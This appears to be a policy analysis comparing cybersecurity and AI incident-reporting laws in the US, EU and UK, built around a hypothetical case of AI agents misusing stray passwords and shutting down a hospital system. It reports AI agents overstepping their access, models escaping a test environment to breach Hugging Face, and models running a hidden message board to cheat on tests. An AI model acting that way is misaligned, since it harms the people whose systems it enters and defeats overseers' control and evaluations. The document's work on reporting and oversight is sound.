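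The statement is also weaker than the exemption in CISA 2015, because it only explains how two agencies analyse the question and does not bind courts, state attorneys general or private plaintiffs. A small firm may reasonably want its lawyer to read an AI warning before sending it, which delays the warning even when the lawyer will almost certainly approve it.

### Private meetings with officials

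Companies share some useful information in conversation without ever recording it as an indicator. From 2006 to March 2025, they could discuss security with government officials through the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC). The Federal Advisory Committee Act normally requires groups that advise the government to announce their meetings, open them to the public and make their records available. The Department of Homeland Security exempted CIPAC from that law, so an electricity company could describe a weakness in a closed meeting.

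The Department of Homeland Security ended CIPAC in March 2025. Its successor is ANCHOR-CI, also a government-industry council. Such a council could be useful for the AI warnings that CISA 2015 covers badly, because developers could explain a dangerous capability to officials and hospital operators together. AI developers would need seats on ANCHOR-CI, and the secretary of homeland security would need to use their power to grant it an exemption like CIPAC's.

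CIPAC's exemption kept meetings closed, but it did not protect participants from lawsuits or exempt every document from public-records requests. If firm A described its agents' behaviour at a meeting closed under the same terms and left a written summary with the department, the summary would stay private only if CISA 2015 or another law protected it.

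## What cybersecurity law made compulsory, and what it left voluntary

The 1998 directive that asked companies to set up sharing centres said the government would regulate only after "a material failure of the market" to protect Americans' health, safety or well-being, according to Columbia University SIPA's *Comments on Cyber Regulatory Harmonization* (2023). Lawmakers and regulators have since made companies disclose much about cyber incidents, mostly to authorities, customers and investors. They have rarely made a company warn others in its industry, and CISA 2015 left such sharing voluntary.

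| Rule | Who must tell whom | About what | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's breach law, as amended | A business tells the residents whose data it lost, and the state attorney general if there are more than 500 | Theft of certain unencrypted personal data | Residents within 30 days of discovery; the attorney general within 15 days of that notice |
| US securities rule, 2023 | A listed company tells the public | A material cyber incident | Four business days after the company decides that the incident is material |
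| US critical-infrastructure act, 2022 (not yet in force) | An operator tells the agency CISA | A substantial cyber incident, or a ransom payment | 72 hours after it reasonably believes the incident occurred; 24 hours after paying |
| US bank rule, 2021 | A bank tells its regulator; a service provider tells its bank customers | A serious disruption | 36 hours for the bank; "as soon as possible" for the provider |
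| US power-grid standard CIP-008 | A power company tells the electricity industry's ISAC and the federal government | Attacks on important grid systems, and attempts | One hour; the end of the next day for attempts |
| EU directive NIS2, 2022 | A company in an essential sector tells a national authority and, where appropriate, its customers | A significant incident | The authority within 24 hours, with more detail within 72 hours and a final report a month later |
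| EU financial regulation DORA, 2022 | A financial firm tells its regulator, and clients whose financial interests suffer | A major computer incident | The regulator within four hours of classing it as major and 24 hours of noticing it, with updates later |

### Customers and investors

California passed the first state breach-notification law in 2002, and every other state eventually followed. The laws let people protect themselves, for example by freezing their credit after thieves take their Social Security numbers. California's law also requires a firm that holds personal data for another business to tell that business immediately after discovering a breach. A payroll company would have to alert the hospital whose staff records it had lost, because the hospital must then warn its staff. It would not have to tell other payroll companies how the thieves got in.

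*Regulating Cyber Incidents* points out that most early reporting requirements concerned personal data, so a company could suffer an attack that closed its factory and have no duty to report it. The hospital in the hypothetical case could also have no duty to report, because firm B's agent shut down the hospital's scheduling system but did not necessarily expose any patient's data.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates companies with publicly traded shares, adopted its rule in July 2023. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. The company must decide whether an incident is material without unreasonable delay, but the four-day deadline for disclosing it starts only when the company decides that it is. A company that needs three weeks to assess an attack's damage can therefore disclose the attack almost a month after discovering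 it.

In *‘Cyclops Blink’ Shows Why the SEC’s Proposed Cybersecurity Disclosure Rule Could Undermine*, Hondagneu-Messner, McInerney and Raul (2022) criticized the SEC's original proposal for having no exception for active police investigations. The final rule lets companies delay disclosure if the US attorney general finds that it would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. Companies may also leave out technical details if publishing them would hamper their repairs.

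The Atlantic Council's *Who's afraid of the SEC* argues that public disclosure helps the wider cybersecurity community as well as investors. This is partly right, since rival companies can read the notices too. But companies write them for shareholders, who mainly want to know what the incident will cost. The rule lets companies omit the kind of detail an engineer at another company would want, such as which weakness the attackers used.

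### Critical infrastructure

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) is the broadest US attempt to replace voluntary reports with compulsory ones. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) traces it to concerns after the SolarWinds attack, in which spies hid malicious code in updates to widely used software, and the Colonial Pipeline attack, in which ransomware led a company to shut down a major fuel pipeline. At the time of both attacks, the government relied on victims to come forward.

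The duties do not yet bind private companies because they depend on a rule that the agency CISA has not issued. CISA proposed the rule in April 2024 and missed the October 2025 legal deadline to finalize it. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the final version went to the White House for review on October 1, 2026, and was still pending on November 10. It appears not to have come out since. For now, only federal civilian agencies must report incidents to CISA.

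The text of the final rule is not public, so its scope could differ from the proposal's. Poireault (2026), in *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for Sweeping New Cyber Reporting Rules*, cites an estimate that the proposed rule would cover about 316,000 organisations, including hospitals. CISA could subpoena an organisation that failed to report. Reports would be exempt from public-records requests, and the government could not use them as evidence in enforcement actions, but neither protection would cover the incident itself.

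Congress did want other companies to benefit from the reports. The Act tells CISA to turn them into anonymised accounts of attack campaigns and pass these to ISACs, infrastructure operators and others. Once the victim has reported, the law requires the agency, rather than the victim, to warn others. This works only if the report arrives early. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, noted in 2022 that officials who learn of an attack late lose time they need to share information about common technical vulnerabilities.

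CIRCIA would not have required firm A to report its March discovery. The Act excludes events that put a computer system in imminent danger without compromising it, and A had seen the behaviour only in its own product. The hospital might have to report the May shutdown, though its lawyers could argue about whether an agent the hospital itself had installed acted "without lawful authority", as the definition of an incident requires.

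### Where regulators came closest to requiring peer sharing

Banking is the sector where companies are most likely to be expected to share information with their peers. In November 2014 the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council, through which US bank regulators coordinate, recommended that institutions of all sizes join FS-ISAC, the financial sector's sharing centre. It also said that it *expected* managers to stay aware enough of cyber threats to assess the risk and respond.

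A bank would not lightly ignore even a recommendation, because its examiners come back regularly, but it could join FS-ISAC, read every alert and never contribute one. Similarly, the lowest level of preparedness in the council's 2015 self-assessment tool included belonging or subscribing to a source of threat information, while a formal process for sharing such information with other organisations appeared only at the next level. The tool was voluntary, and the council retired it in August 2025.

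The electricity industry went further. Under the reliability standard CIP-008, companies that run important parts of the grid must report certain attacks, and even some failed attempts, to the industry's sharing centre, the Electricity ISAC, which can alert other power companies. The companies need not contact one another. The arrangement is not quite compulsory sharing among equals, because the North American Electric Reliability Corporation runs the centre and also enforces the standard, although it keeps the two functions apart.

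### "May" and "shall" in European law

NIS2 covers sectors such as energy, transport and health, and each EU country has to write it into national law. DORA has applied directly to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. Both contain an article on sharing information with peers, and this sharing is voluntary even though both articles use the word "shall".

Article 29 of NIS2 requires governments to ensure that companies can exchange information with one another "on a voluntary basis", and to help set up the arrangements for doing so. Companies must tell the authorities when they join or leave such an arrangement. Article 30 also lets companies report near misses voluntarily.

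Under Article 45 of DORA, financial firms "may exchange amongst themselves" information about cyber threats. The exchange must aim to make them more resilient, take place within a trusted community, and protect confidential information, personal data and competition. Firms that choose to share must also define who can take part in the arrangement, and each must notify its regulator when it joins or leaves. Firms that don't share have none of these duties.

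Other articles impose duties that are closer to the hypothetical case. Article 13 of DORA requires EU financial firms to have the staff and capabilities to gather information about vulnerabilities and threats and analyse how these could affect them, but the firms have no duty to tell their peers what they find. Article 23 of NIS2 requires a company to tell customers who may be affected by a significant cyber threat what they can do to protect themselves. If B were subject to that article and knew that its agent could misuse stray passwords, the hospital would have a good argument that B had to warn it before anything happened. Neither law would require A to warn B.

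Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would similarly require a short notice within 24 hours and a full report within 72, according to the UK government's *Incident reporting* (2025). The duty would cover some cases where attackers have got into a system and are waiting to act, even if they have done no damage yet. Technology providers could also have to notify customers of significant incidents. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that the House of Commons considered the House of Lords' amendments on November 24.

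### What compulsion costs

The best-documented drawback of mandatory reporting is duplication. The Department of Homeland Security counted 52 federal reporting requirements in effect or proposed in September 2023, according to *DHS Calls for Critical Harmonization of Cyber Incident Reporting* (2023), an alert by the law firm Wiley. Deadlines ranged from one hour to 60 days. Only three of the 22 agencies that already required reports accepted another agency's form (Healey, *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?*, 2026). A power company may have to report one attack to several agencies, each with its own deadline and definition (Ampyx Cyber, *CIRCIA Harmonization*, 2026).

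CIRCIA could make this worse because it is meant to add to the rules for particular industries, not replace them, according to *Cybersecurity 2026* (Dahl, George and colleagues, 2026). The White House cyber director has said that "a lot of attention" went into fitting the final rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). Nobody outside the government can check this until the rule is published.

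A short deadline can also produce a report with little in it. Wiley's *Cyber Proposals Should Reject Impractical Obligations and Victim Shaming* argues that 24 hours is often too short to establish reliable facts. Wiley has an interest here because it advises companies that have to report, but the problem is real. At a 2021 congressional hearing, Kimberly Denbow of the American Gas Association asked for 72 hours. With less time, she argued, companies would just be "spitting information" to CISA, which would return with more questions anyway (GovCIO Media's *Cyber Incident Reporting Key to Robust Federal Security Strategies*). Congress chose 72 hours the following year. Deadlines also do not guarantee prompt reports. *Delay in Reporting Security Incidents in Critical Information Systems* (2026) describes late reporting in Europe as a systemic problem despite clear limits of 24 and 72 hours.

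The third complaint is that agencies cannot use what they receive. Another Wiley alert, *IG Report Finds Cyber Info Sharing Works but Barriers Remain*, says companies want to know what the new reports are for and whether agencies can make meaningful use of them. In its 2024 proposal, CISA expected about 210,000 reports over eleven years, at a total cost to companies and government of $2.6 billion. That is roughly $12,000 a report, which may be worthwhile if each one prevents several more attacks, but not if nobody reads them. In September 2026, CISA had hundreds of critical vacancies but was close to filling them, according to *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* (Geller, 2026). For CIRCIA, the complaint is still a prediction, because compulsory reporting has not started.

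### Healey's answer

Jason Healey, who studies cyber policy at Columbia University, thinks governments are trying to harmonise their forms too early. They should first decide what action or decision each report is supposed to lead to. That purpose would determine the deadline and the questions on the form. Applied to the rules above, his test might give these answers:

| Purpose | What the recipient does with the report | How soon it is needed | What it has to contain |
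|---|---|---|---|
| Warn the next likely victims | Sends an alert to similar companies | Hours | The method of attack and its traces, even if unconfirmed |
| Let customers protect themselves | Changes passwords, or switches off a product | Hours or days | What is affected and what to do |
| Inform investors | Reassesses the company's value | Days, once the company knows the scale | Likely costs and disruption |
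| Find trends and improve rules | Compares many incidents | Months | Confirmed causes, in standard categories |

The framework deals well with the complaint about thin notices. A warning to other companies has to go out quickly, even if it is short. A report used to find trends has to be complete, so it can take longer. One form with one deadline will serve at least one of these purposes badly.

Some overlap in reporting requirements is reasonable. Cisco's *Regulatory harmonization in cyber incident reporting* questions the push for identical deadlines because CISA's security mission differs from other regulators' missions. Healey's approach allows for such differences, but it doesn't justify making a company type the same name, date and list of affected systems into several incompatible websites.

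The framework is less helpful when an agency cannot use the reports it receives. Any agency can state a purpose for collecting reports, and CISA's 2024 proposal included a section on purposes. A harder test would be to ask an agency what it did with last year's reports, and to drop any question whose answers it never used. Even then, an agency with a clear purpose may not have the analysts to pursue it.

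### Does the pattern hold?

Cybersecurity law has generally required companies to report to authorities and notify people affected by an incident, but has left sharing information with peers voluntary. None of the rules for banking, listed companies or European industry requires companies to warn competitors about their own weaknesses, or penalises them for staying out of an information exchange.

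CIP-008 is the strongest counterexample, because it requires power companies to give information to an industry sharing centre. If several other industries had copied it, the pattern would look more like a result of which laws were examined. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products with digital parts, is a second exception. From December 2027, it will require a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component to report it to whoever makes or maintains that component. If firm A had built its agent on another company's model, and the model counted as a component, A might have to tell that company about vulnerabilities it found in the model. The warning could then reach B if B used the same model, but A would have no duty to warn B as a competitor.

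After Congress passed CISA 2015, CSIS's *Should Companies Be Required to Share Information About Cyberattacks?* called on lawmakers to go further and require companies to disclose technical details of attacks as well as the fact that they had happened. CIRCIA later required companies to report, but to an agency. A White House memo of December 7, 2026 tells regulators to encourage voluntary sharing both with the government and within industry (Geller 2026, *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing*). Regulators have 12 months to look for ways to reduce the liability that companies risk by reporting, though companies would still have to fix the vulnerabilities they disclose (Stan 2026, *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months*).

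The pattern has practical reasons. A regulator can check whether a report arrived, but would struggle to define which competitors a company must warn, or to tell a useful warning from a token one. An agency or an ISAC can also remove the victim's name before passing the information on. Lobbying may also have played a part, since companies have many reasons to resist telling rivals about their faults.

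In the hypothetical case, this history helps A more than B. A can point out that legislators wrote many disclosure rules without requiring a company in its position to warn a competitor. But under both the bank regulators' 2014 statement and DORA, keeping up with known threats is part of running a company properly. Although neither applies to a seller of hospital software, the hospital could cite both against B as examples of what careful companies do.

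## AI laws that already require incident reports

Like cybersecurity law, the first AI reporting laws require a developer to notify an authority about a serious incident, but not to warn competitors. California's duty has applied since January 2026. Similar duties take effect in New York and Illinois on January 1, 2027, and the European Union has separate rules for general-purpose models. The three states' thresholds are so high that none of the AI incidents described so far clearly meets them.

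### Four sets of rules

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) came first, and the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes most of its definitions from that bill. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed a third version, SB 315, on July 6, 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as sharing one template, with Illinois adding mandatory independent audits. Many of the Illinois duties do not start until 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026).

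In Europe, the AI Act requires incident reports, and a code of practice sets out the details. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the companies that signed the code's safety chapter. Meta did not sign, so it must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

The Illinois column in the table is based on the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* as it stood before final passage, except for the penalties, which come from the Daily Herald.

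| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU rules for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Companies that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | The same as California | Companies that used at least 10²⁵ operations to train a model deployed in the EU, unless the European AI Office exempts them |
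| What triggers a report | A "critical safety incident" | The same | The same | Death; serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Who receives it | The Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the attorney general | The European AI Office |
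| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer decides, or has good reason to believe, that an incident has occurred | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe it | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation | Civil penalties, which the attorney general can seek | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
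| Confidentiality | Exempt from public-records requests | The same | The same | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |
| Do competitors learn of it? | Only through a yearly anonymised summary, from 2027 | The same, from 2028 | The same, from 2029 | Not routinely |

All three states require a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury to alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

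A **critical safety incident** in the state laws is any one of these:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A "catastrophic risk" becomes real and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deceptive techniques against its own developer to get round its controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. Behaviour in a test designed to elicit such deception does not count.

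A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded human control. Only the deception category can apply when nobody has been harmed.

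California and New York require frontier developers of any size to report critical safety incidents, but the penalty clauses cover only those with annual revenue above $500 million. Enforcement against these larger developers may soon become more active. On November 17, New York's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

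### Why competitors learn so little

The California Legislature states in the Act's findings that incident reports are meant to keep public authorities informed of emerging risks. It did not design them for engineers at other companies. The Office of Emergency Services may pass a report to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or state agencies, but the Act does not list competitors with the same problem as recipients.

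An engineer would learn little from the report anyway. California's reporting form must cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the developer was using the model internally. It need not cover the cause, how often the behaviour occurs, or what others should test. The yearly summary then removes names and combines the incidents. Wei and Heim note that incident information can help people estimate risks for insurance. Totals may be good enough for that, but an engineer needs the details of each incident.

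The EU code requires much fuller reports. Kodama and Chen write that a signatory must give the root cause, the chain of events, any patterns it noticed while monitoring the model, and the fixes it made or recommends. It must update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, then send a final report within 60 days. Signatories must also tell the businesses and people who use their models how to report incidents. A hospital's complaint is therefore more likely to reach the company that trained the model, but the code does not require the company to share what it learns with competitors.

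Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that states use an existing platform for financial regulators to share the confidential reports they receive. The RAISE Act already lets New York send reports to other government bodies, and shared reports stay exempt from public-records requests. Sharing reports would help officials in other states recognise patterns, but they would still need a way to warn companies.

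Some information becomes public without an incident. All three states require a frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new model, and a large developer must include summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments. Competitors can read these reports. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, but those summaries are confidential. California also protects safety staff who tell the attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, so officials may hear of a danger before it causes an incident.

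### What Europe has postponed, and what Congress might add

The EU's AI Act also has reporting rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or form part of a medical device. The provider must report a serious incident to a national regulator, normally within 15 days. In May 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the main high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The reporting duty applies only to high-risk systems, so it will have little practical effect until those rules start. The delay does not affect the rules for general-purpose models, which the European Commission has been able to enforce since August 2026.

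The United States has no federal equivalent yet. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026, with four cosponsors. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a blog post, describes the bill as the core frontier-oversight part of a 269-page discussion draft. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, reported in early December that this bill and two others, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and set up evaluations of advanced models. None would override stronger state laws. The SAFE AI Act would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could notice a problem without waiting for a report. As described, the bills would mainly give federal officials more information rather than increase sharing among developers.

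### The Hugging Face breach

The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face shows how the California and EU reporting thresholds differ. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16, and OpenAI took responsibility on July 21. According to GovAI, California officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, whereas OpenAI notified the EU authorities.

GovAI doesn't give the reasoning behind the California officials' conclusion, but they could have reached it from the statute. The categories for stolen weights and loss of control require a death or an injury, and neither company reported one. A cyberattack without human oversight can be a catastrophic risk only on the scale of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage, and neither company described anything close to that.

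The deception category is the hardest to rule out. OpenAI's models escaped a test environment meant to contain them, during a test designed to measure hacking, not deception. Escaping an environment does not necessarily involve deceiving the people who run it, so the officials' reading is reasonable, but the wording also allows the opposite view. An official who wanted to require a report could have argued that the models concealed what they were doing, and that the breach demonstrated a higher catastrophic risk because OpenAI itself took it as a sign that the models' hacking ability carries over to real systems. The secret message board that other OpenAI models set up to share ideas for cheating on tests seems closer to what legislators had in mind.

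The New York and Illinois laws would probably have led to the same result had they been in force, because they use the same definition. Their 72-hour deadline is much shorter than California's 15 days, but it applies only to incidents that meet the definition.

The EU code is broader because it covers serious cybersecurity breaches with no minimum number of deaths or dollar losses. It is unclear whether OpenAI had to notify the EU or chose to. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which Kodama and Chen quote, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. If the models in the test were unreleased, OpenAI could argue that the rules did not cover them. GovAI does not give the date of the notice, so readers cannot tell whether it arrived within five days.

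OpenAI's public statement led Anthropic to search its own records, which a report to California would not have done. The state's first yearly summary is due on January 1, 2027, more than five months after OpenAI's announcement, and it does not have to mention an incident that fell below the threshold. The EU authorities received a notice, but GovAI points out that EU rules do not require developers to routinely share the lessons across the industry, or require an independent investigation.

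OpenAI's statement helped a competitor within days, which could count as a success for voluntary disclosure. But OpenAI came forward after Hugging Face had already gone public. A company would face much less pressure to speak if its models broke into a victim's systems and the victim never noticed.

### Firm A's discovery under each law

Suppose firm A is a large frontier developer and all four sets of rules are in force in March, when it finds that its agents respond to being blocked by using login details left in files. Even then, none of the rules would require it to report the finding.

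A's discovery meets no part of California's definition. Nobody has died or been hurt, and there has been no catastrophic harm. The agents got round an obstacle, but they did not deceive A to subvert its monitoring. The result is the same in New York and Illinois. The EU code requires a report only if there has been a death, some other serious harm, a disruption or a breach, and A has found only a worrying pattern in its own product. If A is a smaller company that builds agents on another developer's model, these laws do not cover it.

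It is harder to say whether the hospital's shutdown in May would have to be reported. If firm B did not train the model behind its agent, the reporting duty would fall on the company that did. The hospital's $40 million loss is below the $1 billion threshold in the state laws. If a patient died because the shutdown delayed an operation, the developer might have to report a loss of control that caused a death, although its lawyers would dispute both the loss of control and its role in the death. In the EU, a hospital could well count as critical infrastructure, and the developer might have only two days to report a serious disruption.

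None of these reports would have helped B in time, because the laws require a company to report an event, and in March A had found only a flaw. By the time that flaw caused a reportable event, it would already have harmed the hospital.

### How a promise to share can become binding

A developer can still make sharing a legal duty for itself by promising it in its safety framework. California and New York require every large frontier developer to write, publish and follow such a framework, and Illinois will do so from 2028. In California and New York, a developer that breaks its own framework faces the same penalties as one that fails to report an incident, so the state's attorney general can seek a penalty if the developer breaks a firm promise to warn other developers.

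The laws do not require that promise. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer tests for dangerous capabilities, secures its model weights, and identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. Warning other companies is not one of them. The closest subject is how the developer incorporates "industry-consensus best practices". If the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI adopted a standard on sharing, developers would find it harder to leave sharing out of their frameworks. But California only requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" such standards, so a developer could perhaps explain that it takes a different approach. New York's wording is a little stronger, because the developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject.

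Wording matters a great deal here. Compare two invented promises:

- "We may share relevant safety findings with other developers where appropriate."
- "Within 14 days of confirming a flaw that could contribute to a catastrophic risk, we will send a written warning to every member of the Frontier Model Forum."

A company could ignore the first promise for years without violating it, but an attorney general could enforce the second by asking when the company confirmed the problem and requesting a copy of its warning. Even the second promise would probably not cover A's discovery, because frameworks deal with catastrophic risks and the misuse of a few passwords may not be one. A could also promise to share lesser flaws, but it is unclear whether that promise would be part of the legally binding framework.

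This arrangement gives companies a reason not to promise to share, since they can be fined for not sharing only if they have promised to. A developer can also withdraw its promise. If the change is material, it must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days, which would let customers and journalists see what it had dropped. It may not mislead people about whether it follows its framework, although a statement made reasonably and in good faith is exempt.

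Illinois could make these promises easier to check. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it complies with the Act's framework section, which includes following its own framework. If the company had promised to warn others, the auditor could look for those warnings. According to the Illinois General Assembly's text from before the bill passed, the company must then publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the auditor's report. The Forum's private agreement has no comparable requirements.

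New York may go further by regulation. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026), as reproduced by Public.Law, allows the state's AI office to consider additional reporting or publication requirements, including for "sharing plans and protocols". The phrase is ambiguous, but it could let the office require developers to publish their plans for sharing safety information. It does not let the office require them to send warnings to competitors. However, a developer that included a sharing plan in its published framework would have to follow it.

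Voluntary federal guidance can become binding in a similar way. California and New York may each designate a federal law, regulation or *guidance document* whose reporting standards are at least as strict as their own. A developer may then choose to comply with the federal standard instead, but it violates state law if it fails to meet that standard. If California designated the joint federal guidance of October 2026, which covers near misses as well as incidents, developers that chose to follow it could become legally required to report near misses. They would have little reason to choose it, however, because California's own law requires reports on a much narrower set of events.

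In both states, only the attorney general can seek these penalties. New York's Act expressly gives private parties no right to sue over a violation. So the hospital could not recover its losses under either statute, though it might still cite a broken promise as evidence of carelessness in a negligence claim.

### Seven recommendations, and the Forum's warning

GovAI, a research organisation, published seven recommendations on September 18, 2026, that would close many of these gaps. The Frontier Model Forum had warned in May that overly broad reporting duties could discourage companies from sharing early signs of trouble, but the two groups disagree on fewer points than one might expect.

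| GovAI's recommendation | What it could have changed | How it fits with the Forum's position |
|---|---|---|
| Make near misses reportable | California would probably have received a report on the Hugging Face breach | Conflicts: the Forum would generally leave near misses to voluntary channels |
| Include incidents during training, testing and internal use | The EU rules would clearly cover breakouts by unreleased models | Compatible if the definition is precise |
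| Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses | Outsiders could have examined questions that OpenAI's own review left open | The Forum does not address it |
| Require more reliable ways to trace an agent to its source | Hugging Face might have known sooner whose agent it was | The Forum does not address it |
| Specify what data developers must keep | Every developer would have records to search, as Anthropic did | The Forum does not address it |
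| Try out safe harbors for early, candid reports | Companies would risk less by reporting | Compatible: the Forum wants clearer legal protection for sharing |
| Require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out, and make sure lessons are shared across the industry | Other developers would not have had to rely on a press statement | Partly conflicts: the Forum prefers voluntary sharing |

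CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has proposed a similar combination of a compulsory reporting system for defined incidents, a voluntary one for other incidents, and a third for reports from the public. An independent agency would investigate significant incidents.

The Forum's best argument is that if sharing information could itself create a duty to report, organisations would "rationally limit what they share". Suppose a law required developers to report every near miss within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one had occurred. If A wrote to other developers about its agents on March 12, the letter would prove what A knew on that date. Each recipient that tested its own agents and found the same behaviour would then have 72 hours to report it. Some companies' lawyers would therefore advise them not to write such letters, or not to run the tests.

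This argument is weaker if the law requires A to report the problem anyway, because A then gives up less by also telling its competitors. A general duty also makes honesty less of a disadvantage, because rivals have to report their near misses too. The greater danger is that companies stop looking for problems so that they have none to report. GovAI's proposal on preserving data would help, because an investigator could later see what the company should have noticed, but it would not make companies run tests.

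The Forum is also right that a vague duty could produce more reports than officials can handle, but a precise duty could avoid this. Anthropic's search of its transcripts raised millions of alerts but confirmed only four cases of a model getting into outside systems. A law requiring developers to report every case in which an agent enters someone else's system without permission, whether or not it does harm, would have produced four reports. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported Illinois's bill, according to the Daily Herald, which shows that developers will accept some duties. But the bill set a very high threshold, so their support is little evidence that they would accept a lower one.

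A narrow rule of that kind would have covered the Hugging Face breach but not A's discovery, because A saw the behaviour only in its own product. To cover that discovery, a law would have to include flaws that appear in testing, which companies find constantly. A useful threshold is much harder to write for flaws than for break-ins, so the Forum's preference for voluntary channels is more persuasive for flaws.

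Neither side has measured how an AI reporting duty affects candour. Comparing countries may not settle the question soon, because few countries have a working system. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed public information on 24 countries up to August 31, 2026, and found that fewer than 30% of them, so at most seven, had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

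### How aviation combines duties with protection

Aviation offers the best evidence that mandatory and voluntary reporting can coexist. US aircraft operators must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, of every accident and certain serious incidents. Federal regulations list those incidents, which include a few specific near misses, such as when a pilot has to obey a cockpit collision warning to avert a substantial risk of hitting another aircraft.

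The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates US aviation, began the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over receiving the reports in 1976. NASA's analysts remove the names, look for hazards and publish what they learn, so other pilots and airlines hear about a problem without finding out who reported it.

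A pilot who reports also gets some protection from the FAA. The agency does not use the reports to punish people, and if it learns of a violation in another way, it will waive the fine or suspension under these conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot was unqualified.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.
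- The pilot can prove that they sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of becoming aware of it.

Aviation staff have sent more than two million reports, which would be unlikely if any compulsory reporting destroyed candour. The reports also support part of the Forum's case, because aviation rules require reports of only a short list of near misses and give people a protected way to report the others.

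Aviation's success would be harder to copy in AI. Removing names from reports protects pilots far better than it would protect frontier developers, because thousands of pilots fly the same kinds of aircraft but only a handful of companies develop frontier AI. Pilots mainly fear losing their licences, which the FAA can promise not to take away, but developers also fear lawsuits and losing customers, which a regulator cannot rule out. Few companies joined the railway version of the system, so having NASA run a reporting channel does not guarantee that an industry will use it.

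### What a safe harbor for AI reports should cover

The state laws give incident reports limited confidentiality. California and New York exempt the reports from public-records requests, but neither Act prevents an injured person from asking a court to order the company to hand over its report, or bars the use of the report as evidence. Both Acts also preserve people's existing legal rights and remedies.

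Kolt and colleagues proposed in 2024 that regulation protect developers from liability arising from their participation in a reporting system. They also proposed penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting, and suggested that independent auditors could help detect it. Combining protection with penalties is sensible, because a company protected for any report could file a vague one and withhold the important facts.

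How much the public loses from a safe harbor depends on what it protects the company from. For example, A could have reported its discovery to a state office in March.

| Protection | Effect on A | Effect on the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty for a violation that the report reveals | A can report without fear of a fine | None; it can still sue |
| Nobody may use the report as evidence against A | A can write frankly | It has to prove what A knew from other evidence, such as A's test records |
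| No liability for harm from the flaw | A has the strongest reason to report | It cannot recover its $40 million from A |

It seems worth trying to protect companies that report incidents from penalties and from having the reports used as evidence against them. These protections would remove much of the risk of reporting while still letting injured parties sue over the accident. Full immunity for the harm would go too far, because a company could report a dangerous flaw, keep selling the product without fixing it, and owe nothing to the customers it injured. Immunity would also benefit large developers most, since they have the staff to report every flaw they find.

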